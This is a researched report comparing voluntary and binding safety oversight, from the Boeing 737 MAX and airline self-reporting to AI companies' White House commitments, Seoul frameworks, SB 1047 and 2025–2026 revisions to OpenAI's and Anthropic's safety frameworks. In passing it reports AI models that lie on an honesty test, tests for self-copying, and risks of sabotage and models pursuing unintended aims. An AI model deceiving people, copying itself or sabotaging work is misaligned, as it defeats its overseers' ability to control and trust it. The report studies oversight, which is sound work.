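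The MAX had new software that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and a false reading triggered it in both crashes. The first, in Indonesia in October 2018, killed 189 people, and the second, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020). Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft.

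After an 18-month investigation, the Democratic majority's staff on the House transportation committee found several cases in which Boeing's authorised employees had failed to tell the FAA about problems. In 2016, for instance, one raised concerns inside the company but did not pass them on to the FAA, and Boeing did not make adequate changes, Business Jet Traveler reported. Boeing also knew, but was not required to disclose, that one of its test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly in a simulator. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.

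Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) notes the finding that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing." The FAA replied that its certification process was well established and had consistently produced safe designs, but accepted that it had lessons to learn.

Delegation resembles self-regulation in that the company's employees do the checking, but Boeing could not have sold the MAX without certification. The government set the standards, could take back the delegated work and could ground the fleet. The crashes are therefore evidence about what happens when a binding regime relies on employees of the company under inspection, not about what happens when a company is held only to its promises.

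These failures also show that a company can obey the law and still build something dangerous. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said of the MAX that "it was compliant and not safe, and people died," according to Good Morning America. Bear Stearns had also met its requirements. A compulsory test is no better than a voluntary one if it measures the wrong thing, and the regulator may not know enough to notice. AI laws that require audits will have the same problem if the auditors depend on developers for their fees and information.

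Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act gave the FAA a say in which employees a manufacturer may appoint to act for it and made it unlawful to interfere with their work. It also required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, such as details of systems that can override a pilot, some of which Boeing had been free to withhold. The act kept delegation because the FAA could not have replaced thousands of company engineers, but here too a disaster led to stronger binding rules.

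### What the investigators did not see

Anyone who collects cases of failed oversight will tend to find disasters, because public inquiries follow events such as rig explosions. This makes it easy to overestimate how dangerous voluntary arrangements are. In a hypothetical example, 80 industries rely on voluntary schemes and 20 on binding rules, and a tenth of each group suffers a disaster. Eight of the ten disasters happen under voluntary schemes, so a reader who studies only disasters will blame the schemes, although both groups had the same disaster rate.

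In *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas (2011), three dissenting members of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, object to the majority's account on similar grounds. They point out that large financial firms also failed in Britain, Germany, Spain and Iceland, in many cases under stricter regulation than in the United States. An explanation that depends on something unique to American supervision, such as the voluntary programme, cannot account for those failures. The comparison is loose, because a country can have strict rules but enforce them weakly, and the dissenters do not show that each of these firms faced stricter supervision than Bear Stearns. Even so, the foreign failures make it hard to argue that the programme's voluntary status was the main cause of the crisis.

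Hindsight also distorts what investigators notice in the files. Auditors who know that mortgages brought down Bear Stearns will pay attention to every memo about mortgages. The files of a bank that survived might contain just as many warnings about risks that never materialized. Finding out whether the SEC's staff had ignored unusually clear signals would require comparing the memos about Bear Stearns with those about the other four banks and with Federal Reserve examiners' notes on commercial banks.

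The three cases are therefore very weak evidence of how often voluntary schemes fail compared with binding ones. They are better evidence of the order of events and of what officials thought they could do. The documents show that the offshore regulator proposed a rule, accepted a voluntary standard and waited 15 years to try again, and that SEC staff saw risks at Bear Stearns and did not press the bank to reduce them. Those facts would support the mechanisms critics describe even if neither disaster had happened, although we might not have learned of them.

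### Airlines report their own mistakes

Aviation also has one of the most successful records of voluntary safety work. After several fatal airline crashes in the mid-1990s, two official commissions called for an 80% cut in the accident rate within ten years. According to *A Stellar CAST* (Matthews, 2007), a White House commission set the goal in February 1997, while manufacturers and airlines were forming their own safety group. The government and industry efforts merged into the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, whose members study accident data, agree on the measures most likely to save lives and adopt them voluntarily.

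The team began with the causes of past crashes, such as flying a working aircraft into a mountain. GAO's *Aviation Safety* found that the problems on the government's list accounted for more than three-quarters of fatal commercial accidents between 1988 and 1997. Over time the team turned to information about near misses. Much of it comes from reporting programmes in which pilots, mechanics and other employees describe their own errors and airlines disclose their own violations, usually in exchange for lighter treatment by the FAA.

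The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* reports that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell 83% between 1998 and 2008, a much larger improvement than anyone has credibly attributed to Responsible Care or 33/50. This figure isn't directly comparable with the original target, which counted fatal accidents per million flight hours, because the risk of death also depends on how many people each accident kills. Crashes are also so rare that a few bad years before 1998 would make the following decade look better.

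The FAA gives joint credit to new aircraft, regulations and other work, and that credit is hard to divide. For example, modern terrain-warning equipment alerts pilots when they are about to hit the ground, and Flight Safety Foundation (2009) reported that no aircraft with a working set had ever crashed that way. The FAA had made the equipment compulsory on American airliners by 2005. Every major airline took part in the safety team, so researchers also have no outsiders to compare with its members, the same problem they face with INPO.

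The reporting programmes would make little sense without binding law. A pilot who admits to straying from an assigned altitude benefits only because the FAA could otherwise impose a penalty. The law also stops rival airlines from saving money by skipping basic maintenance, so companies that share information about their mistakes do not fall behind competitors with no standards. An AI company that reported its near misses in a country with no safety law would have no penalty to escape and might only be giving its critics material.

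The exchange can go wrong if the regulator becomes too lenient. In 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required crack inspections on 46 aircraft, then kept flying them for days with the consent of an FAA supervisor. FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and in 2008 the agency proposed a fine of $10.2 million. ATA's *Smart Skies*, testimony that year from the airlines' trade association, defended the reporting programmes, crediting them with revealing the precursors of accidents. It also quoted the head of the Flight Safety Foundation calling American commercial aviation the safest system in the world. The programmes continued, but the FAA began requiring airlines to show they had stopped a violation before they could claim the lighter treatment.

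## From 2021 to 2024: the first AI commitments and how far they were kept

Airlines report their own mistakes partly because the FAA could otherwise punish them. AI developers had no comparable regulator in 2021, when Han, Lenaerts and colleagues asked whether voluntary safety promises could work among companies racing to build the same technology. In their model (*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, 2022), such promises make development safer, provided that someone punishes the developers who break them. The leading AI companies made their first joint promises to a government in 2023, with no penalty for breaking them.

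### A race that starts with a promise

In the model, two developers compete to finish the same AI system. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions or skips them. Precautions cost 1 unit, and a developer that takes them moves at a speed of 1. Skipping them costs nothing and, in Han and colleagues' main example, gives a speed of 1.5. The two developers also divide 4 units of revenue every round in proportion to their speed. The race is 100 steps long, and the winner takes a prize of 10,000, or half of it in a tie. A winner that skipped precautions in every round may suffer a disaster and lose everything it earned.

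If both developers are careful, each earns 51 units a round, which is 50 for half the prize plus 2 in revenue, minus 1 for precautions. A reckless developer racing a careful one finishes first and earns 152.4 a round if it avoids disaster, while the careful one earns 0.6. If both are reckless, each earns 77 if it avoids disaster. A reckless developer's expected earnings are these figures multiplied by its chance of avoiding disaster.

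| Risk of disaster | Both careful | Both reckless | Reckless against a careful rival | Careful against a reckless rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 61.6 | 121.9 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 51 | 38.5 | 76.2 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 51 | 7.7 | 15.2 | 0.6 |

At a 20% risk, both developers do best by being reckless. At 50%, both would be better off if both were careful, yet each gains more by skipping precautions whatever its rival does. At 90%, a developer with a careful rival no longer gains by being reckless. If a reckless developer's speed is s, self-interest leads to the worse outcome when the risk is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), or between 33% and 78% when s is 1.5.

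A regulator could simply punish every developer that skips precautions. But at low risk this can deter gambles that would have left both developers better off, and nobody knows in advance how risky a new technology is. Han and colleagues therefore let developers choose whether to commit to precautions before the race. The commitment takes effect only if both agree. A developer can then follow one of five strategies:

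- refuse to commit, and skip precautions;
- refuse to commit, but take precautions anyway;
- commit, and then cheat by skipping precautions;
- commit, and take precautions only if the rival has committed too;
- do the same, and also punish a rival that cheats.

Punishing a cheat slows both developers. In the favourable case, the cheat's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and the careful developer's from 1 to 0.7, so the careful developer is now faster. If punishing instead cuts the careful developer's speed from 1 to 0, the cheat keeps moving and some cheats survive. In another version, an outside institution punishes the cheat without slowing the careful developer, and the results are similar.

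Han and colleagues then worked out how 100 developers would behave if they tended to copy whichever strategy earned the most. At low risk, most refuse to commit and skip precautions. At moderate risk, most commit, keep their word and punish those who break theirs. At high risk, most take precautions without committing to anything. In the model, these are the best outcomes for the developers as a group.

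The scheme would not work without the penalty. At a 50% risk, a developer that commits and then cheats earns 76.2 a round against a partner that keeps its word, while the partner earns 0.6. Without punishment, a commitment would mainly help cheats find developers to exploit. Han and colleagues call sanctions "essential" and describe their scheme as closer to enforceable law than to an ordinary code of conduct. Their paper therefore supports letting companies choose whether to make binding commitments, but not non-binding promises.

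The model also leaves out harm to the public. In the model, a disaster wipes out only the reckless developer's earnings, so a 20% risk of one can be worth taking. Counting the harm to bystanders would narrow the range in which recklessness is best and strengthen the case for a rule that applies to everyone. Like the economists' pollution models, this one assumes that a broken promise is visible. Finally, each developer in the model is either always careful or always reckless, whereas a real company may keep the promises that suit it and neglect the others. The team acknowledges this simplification in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022).

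### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the White House's three-page list of commitments, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

Several of the eight promises concerned oversight. The companies would have staff and outside experts "red-team" major new models, attacking them to find out what harm they could do. They would share information about dangers with one another and with governments, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would also guard their unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model. The remaining promises were to publish a report on each significant new model, help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, study risks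 to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Where the original commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful overall than GPT-4 and every other model already released. A company whose next model only matched GPT-4 had therefore not promised to publish a report on it. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the company's own best.

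The text set no penalties for breaking the promises and no deadlines for most of them. Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI agree to follow AI safety rules* (2023) noted that it called for some outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* pointed out a gap that mattered more for safety, which was that companies had promised to test their models but not to delay a release if the results were bad.

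The government presented the list as a stopgap. It called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations and said that new laws would be necessary. The companies stated in the document that they intended to keep to the commitments until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. Critics would nevertheless cite the document as a substitute for law.

A year later, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that companies had kept their commitments unevenly. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, said that OpenAI's reward scheme for reporting flaws excluded flaws in its models, and that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether a model could copy itself, a danger named in the commitments. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which might be an early sign of that ability.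 OpenAI had reportedly rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into a single week. But Stein-Perlman thought that most companies were technically keeping most of their promises, because the wording was loose enough to allow weak versions of them.

The consequences were political and reputational. Senator Brian Schatz (2024) wrote to OpenAI with questions about its safety promises and asked for answers by 13 August. A reader commenting on the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36* argued that critics underestimate such consequences. According to the reader, a company that abandons a promise looks untrustworthy to its employees and to regulators, and if its shares trade publicly, investors may sue it for misleading them. The reader added that large organisations find it much easier to create a safety team than to get rid of one. These are real deterrents, but only if somebody notices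 the breach, which is less likely when the promise is loosely worded.

### Safety frameworks and the Seoul summit

The White House list did not specify what companies should do if a test found something dangerous. Safety frameworks were meant to do so. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), the early frameworks had the same basic structure. Each listed dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and committed the developer to testing whether a model was close to having them. As a model became more dangerous, the developer would protect its weights against more sophisticated thieves and add safeguards before releasing it.

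These frameworks inspired the commitments that Britain and South Korea obtained at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). Sixteen companies signed at first, including Zhipu of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025, defining the level of risk it would consider intolerable and explaining how it would stay below that level. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not stay below that level (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

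That was a much stronger promise than anything in the White House list, but again there was no penalty for breaking it, and each company set its own threshold and judged whether it had crossed it. Companies could also change their approach as long as they explained why in public, and they have since done so. They had to explain how, "if at all", outsiders were involved in checking their work, so a company could comply by stating that no outsider was involved.

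The promise to publish a framework had a deadline, and anyone could check whether a company had met it. By November 2025, the number of signatories had grown to twenty, but eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, still had no published framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The promise required only a document, and so many missing frameworks months after the deadline are little evidence that public embarrassment is enough to make companies comply.

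The frameworks that companies did publish were often too vague to enforce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria and found that their wording made it hard to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%, three times the median. Most companies could have promised far more than they did, since each of those practices was already in use in the industry.

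### Scoring sixteen companies

The most thorough test of the White House commitments came from Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight promises into 30 indicators, each taken from the original wording, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats. For each of the 16 signatories, they searched the company's published documents for evidence up to 31 December 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if they found sufficient evidence and 0 otherwise, which made 480 scores. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 363 (76%). The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

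OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80.0%, Google at 76.7% and Microsoft at 73.3%. Apple scored lowest at 13.3%, and the average was 53.3%. The longer version of *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* gives the full scores, which vary widely between commitments.

| Promise | Average score | Companies with full marks | Companies with zero |
|---|---|---|---|
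| Red-teaming | 35% | 2 | 6 |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | 2 | 0 |
| Protecting model weights | 23% | 1 | 10 |
| Rewarding outside reports of flaws | 34% | 3 | 8 |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 14 | 1 |
| Publishing reports on models | 64% | 1 | 0 |
| Researching risks to society | 55% | 1 | 0 |
| Building AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% | 0 | 5 |

The paper's abstract gives a lower figure for protecting model weights, 17%, with eleven companies scoring zero. The figures differ because Palantir is among those eleven in the abstract but meets all three security indicators in the full table. On either count, most signatories had published no evidence that they were keeping a promise the White House had linked to national security.

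The 92% for marking AI-generated content is misleading because companies that made no audio or image models automatically received full marks. Without that promise, the overall average would be 47%. By contrast, companies that built few models of their own, and so had few weights to protect, scored zero on weight security unless they published evidence. Some of the zeros therefore reflect promises that didn't fit the companies that signed them.

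Companies did better on promises that also served their business. All 16 described what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since buyers want to know. Only five published safety evaluation results, and there was evidence of outside red-teaming at eight. The critics' argument about incentives predicts this pattern, though a company might do more safety testing than it publicises.

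The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, while the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than fifteen months to act before scoring ended, so Wang and colleagues doubt the extra two months explain the gap. They suspect the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. Apple had only five months, which may account for part of its low score.

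Six of the seven early signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers, and none of the later ones did. Inflection, which signed in July but never joined the forum, scored 36.7%, below the average for the September group. One company is weak evidence, but the scores seem to follow the size and ambition of a company's AI work more closely than the date on which it signed.

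### What the scores leave open

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and only one of the eight promises required companies to publish anything about their safety work. A company might protect its weights well but not say how, since a detailed description could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that for each security indicator, at least one company had disclosed something, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

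When the Brennan Center for Justice asked signatories what they had done, the answers did little to fill the gap. Schrantz (2025), replying for Amazon, described its testing and work on watermarks in general terms. In the same correspondence, Google went through the promises one by one. As evidence that it was keeping its promise to share information with governments and other companies, it listed its signature of the Seoul commitments, which are also voluntary.

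The scores may also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

A high score doesn't show that the commitments changed anything, because nobody scored the companies before they signed or scored similar companies that never signed. Part of the search also covered what each company had done since the start of 2023, so it could include work from before the first signatures. Evaluations of the 33/50 pollution programme could at least use emissions figures for members and non-members from before the programme began. There is no similar data for the AI commitments, so OpenAI may have scored 83%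 because the commitments worked or because the White House had asked it to do what it was already doing.

The scores are even weaker evidence about the critics' claim that companies have little reason to build oversight beyond what they promised. Every indicator came from the text of the commitments, so a company's score would not change if it gave an outside auditor access to its safety decisions or cancelled such an audit.

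OpenAI and Anthropic are a partial exception. The commitments asked companies to "work toward" sharing information with governments, but these two voluntarily signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body created to study AI risks, test their models directly. The agreements show that voluntary oversight can grow beyond the original promise, but only two of the 16 companies had signed one.

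### Would the promises help or hinder a law?

Within days of the first announcement, Ee and O’Brien asked whether the commitments would become "a building block for or a blocker to regulation". Many of the experts who welcomed the Seoul commitments expected them to help regulation. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the law professor Gillian Hadfield called them a significant step towards effective regulation. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, said they helped lay the foundation for domestic rules. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also welcomed them, but said other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

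Some people who spoke to Transformer likewise saw the commitments as prototypes for legislation. But Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, thought that voluntary testing would not be enough forever, and that the industry would eventually need "external assessments with teeth."

The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, worried about an effect that the economic models of displacement leave out. People who want safer AI have limited time and political influence, and persuading companies to adopt better frameworks leaves them less time to work on legislation. The center thought this kind of advocacy had brought diminishing returns since the White House commitments. On this view, voluntary commitments can delay a law even if they don't reassure legislators, because they occupy the people who would otherwise campaign for it.

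Federal policy did not clearly support either side. In October 2023, three months after the first commitments, President Biden issued an executive order that placed some binding requirements on AI developers, so the commitments had not stopped the administration from acting. But Congress passed no comparable law, and President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Nobody withdrew the voluntary commitments, so they outlasted the order.

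### SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by the state senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test whether a model could cause critical harm, take precautions against it and be able to shut the model down. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and created a state board to oversee the most powerful models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

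If voluntary commitments displace laws, we would expect the bill's opponents to have used them as an argument, and some did. In August, the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sent legislators a *Floor Alert* (2024) that argued for a national approach and said this was why many of the Chamber's members had signed the White House commitments. OpenAI also mentioned the commitments among federal efforts in its letter opposing the bill (OpenAI 2024). In September, a coalition asking for a veto cited its members' support for the commitments as evidence that they favoured safe AI (CCIA 2024). It also offered to support "something similar" in California, as an executive order or a bill the following year.

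These opponents used the commitments mainly to argue that the federal government should handle the problem. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports Wiener's reply that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of his bill. Congress had passed no comparable law, so leaving the problem to the federal government meant relying on an executive order, federal guidance and the companies' own promises. The commitments made it easier to argue that a national approach already existed.

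Other opponents had different reasons. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the bill premature and said it would stifle innovation. Democratic members of Congress warned of "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit", according to GovTech's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. House Science Committee Democrats added in a letter that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from Californians.

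Newsom (2024) did not mention the companies' promises in his veto message. He objected that the bill singled out large, expensive models when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He said the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", the charge critics usually make against voluntary commitments. He also said that California should not wait for a catastrophe and that safety protocols "must be adopted", with clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors.

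The companies' promises may still have influenced Newsom indirectly. He wanted rules based on evidence and pointed to guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was developing. The institute depended on voluntary agreements for its access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so the companies' cooperation may have made waiting for federal experts look more reasonable. His stated reasons may also differ from his real ones. But neither his objections to the bill's design nor the warnings about California's economy depended on the companies' promises. SB 1047 shows that an industry will use its promises as an argument against a law, but it provides no evidence that the argument decided the outcome.

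The bill's supporters relied on the same promises. Aguirre (2024), who leads the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, said that SB 1047 "simply aimed to hold the largest AI companies accountable" to commitments they had already made. A company cannot easily call a safety test unworkable after telling the White House that it will run one. Senator Scott Wiener called the companies' commitments "admirable" but unenforceable, and said that such promises "rarely work out well for the public" (*Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*). His press release on a new bill, SB 53, said that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments".

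## From 2025: companies loosen some promises and add some oversight

Wiener called the companies' promises unenforceable. Companies can also rewrite them, and since early 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic have changed their safety frameworks so that some duties depend on what rivals do. Over the same period, both companies added oversight that no statute plainly required, which is the best recent evidence against the critics' claim.

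### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, allowed it to release a model only if it rated the model's risk as "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. In April 2025, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced that scale with two thresholds. A model with "High" capability, such as one that could help a novice make a known biological weapon, needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

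The new version also has an exception, which OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists under "Responding to shifts in the frontier landscape". If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger. It must first confirm that the release has happened and judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than that developer. OpenAI reasons that a careless release raises the risk for everyone and limits how much its own safeguards can achieve.

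Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause, and its conditions are weaker than they look. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 90 out of 100 and a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score 40 (the scores are invented). OpenAI could drop to 45 and still be more protective than the rival. It could also argue that a second dangerous model adds little risk when the first is already available. Any other company with the same clause could do the same, so the least careful developer would set the standard for all of them. The main check is the duty to announce the change, because it gives the public a chance to object.

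OpenAI's framework now also requires a written report on whether the safeguards for a dangerous model are good enough, and it tracks AI self-improvement as a separate danger instead of as one aspect of a model's autonomy. But OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, which, according to Fortune, made testing a model's ability to spread disinformation voluntary. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and that it would rely on other policies, such as its ban on using its products for political campaigning.

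### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first framework of this kind. The original version, quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still had an explicit promise to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced that promise with narrower conditions.

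| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | "We will pause training" until the required security is in place | Delay a highly capable model only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if every competitor at that level has strong safeguards that Anthropic has not matched |
| Rivals lack safeguards | "We might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | The strongest safeguards are recommendations for the whole industry, and "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
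| Protecting model weights from hostile states | Required once models can dramatically speed up AI research | Recommended for the industry |
| Public reporting | Summaries of test results and safeguards when a model is released | An overall risk report every three to six months, which also covers some models used only inside the company |
| Outside review | A yearly check that Anthropic followed its own procedures | The same check, plus an expert review of the risk report if it covers a highly capable model and is heavily redacted |

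The earlier promise was always conditional, because a footnote to version 2.2 already contained the sentence about lowering safeguards. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic started from strong safeguards under the old policy and could weaken them if rivals did not have similar ones. Under the new policy, it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do so or if it is well ahead. Anthropic did not remove any protection it already had.

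Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The careful developer in Han and colleagues' model is in the same position and earns almost nothing against a reckless rival. Anthropic (2026) gave two further reasons. It had hoped dangerous test results would persuade governments to act, but the results were too ambiguous, and the political climate had turned against regulation. It also thought no company could meet the highest security standards alone.

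In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher accepts much of this diagnosis and draws the critics' conclusion from it. She writes for the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' policies, and argues that Anthropic's promise failed because it applied only to Anthropic. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the revision but became more positive after studying it, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. They add that if Anthropic believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should push harder for regulation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that officially breaking a commitment showed more integrity than silently breaking it later.

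Anthropic's explanation is strong evidence for the critics' claim about law. The company that had made the most demanding promise now says it can't keep that promise while its rivals are free to do less. Anthropic has an interest in blaming its rivals and the government, but it had less reason to admit that its promise had depended on them. Its account supports the defenders on displacement, however, because Anthropic says the principles behind its policy and similar policies informed laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice.

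### When a promise makes testing costly

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to find that its models had not crossed a threshold, because if a test showed that one had, the company would have to pay for stronger safeguards or even stop work. Critics of voluntary commitments have rarely discussed this effect. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision at Anthropic, as saying that the earlier policy put the company under "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models did not have the dangerous abilities in question. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

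This supports the critics' second claim, that promises themselves can weaken oversight, and it doesn't depend on displacement or unearned trust. A company that had promised nothing could report a worrying test result without having to stop work. A promise to stop puts pressure on the company's own testers, whose findings everyone else relies on.

Anthropic's record shows both the pressure to loosen promises and some resistance to it. In May 2025 it turned on stronger protections against biological and chemical weapons because it could no longer rule out the danger, although it had not confirmed it. In the same month it narrowed the accompanying security standard so that it no longer covered theft by any sophisticated insider. Previously the standard had left out only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that the few employees able to steal a model added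 little to the risk.

A clearer example came in February 2026. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals to an acceptable level. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that ruling out that it had was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, in version 3.0, Anthropic dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one, for models that could double the pace of AI progress.

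A critic could say that Anthropic changed the threshold as its models approached it. But Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, even though it had concluded that the policy did not yet require a case. The report included some of the analysis that a case would have provided, so the public lost a guarantee of future analysis more than it lost analysis of that model.

### Late reports and disputed tests

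Other companies kept the wording of their commitments but argued about what it meant. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's safety report about three weeks later. It said the first release had been experimental. But the public could already use the model, so outsiders lacked the report when it would have been most useful.

Gallagher describes a similar dispute in February 2026. Google had promised to run new safety tests whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". On 12 February it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The updated version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked for new safety results, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing tests applied. It later said it had run further tests, which confirmed that the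 model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report, and Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on that model.

OpenAI's dispute that month was about the wording of its framework. The company classed its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as its first with High capability in cybersecurity. Before such a model is used at large scale inside the company, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model acting on aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet this standard. It argued that the framework was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure.

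The framework gives OpenAI some support because its description of the risk mentions such autonomy, but the requirement itself does not mention it. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both concluded the wording was clear. OpenAI released the model anyway, since no outside body could rule on the question first.

In Gallagher's account, Elon Musk's company xAI committed the clearest breach. It published its framework in August 2025, six months after the deadline set at Seoul. The framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. The company said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

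Companies sometimes report their own lapses. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some of its tests had omitted basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It then extended the permitted interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that the short deadline had led to rushed work. The longer interval may well have improved the tests, but it also shows that a company that writes its own rules can respond to a breach by relaxing them.

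Independent ratings help explain why these disputes remain unresolved. Rost asks the same six questions of six systems of AI governance, including voluntary commitments, and grades each answer on a four-level scale from "strong" to "failing". He finds that no outside body can make a developer answer for a safety decision, which fits these cases. Google explained itself to a campaign group and OpenAI did so in a company report, but neither the group nor the report's readers could impose a penalty. Rost says voluntary commitments have the weakest institutional design of the six systems. His grades are one person's judgment, though he publishes his criteria so that others can challenge them. Stelling and colleagues used more criteria, but they scored the frameworks before Anthropic's 2026 revision.

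### Oversight without a clear legal duty

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced model.

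The decision is evidence against the idea that companies will never give up revenue for safety without a law. OpenAI had a finished flagship model and strong competitors, but its own staff stopped the release. The sacrifice was limited, because the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. A delay of some weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended pause that Anthropic had once promised. The cancellation also partly kept OpenAI's existing promise to hold back dangerous models until they were safe enough, so it doesn't fully refute the claim that companies have little reason to go beyond their promises.

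OpenAI also widened its monitoring of training runs after outside researchers reviewed the system and found gaps, as it described in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

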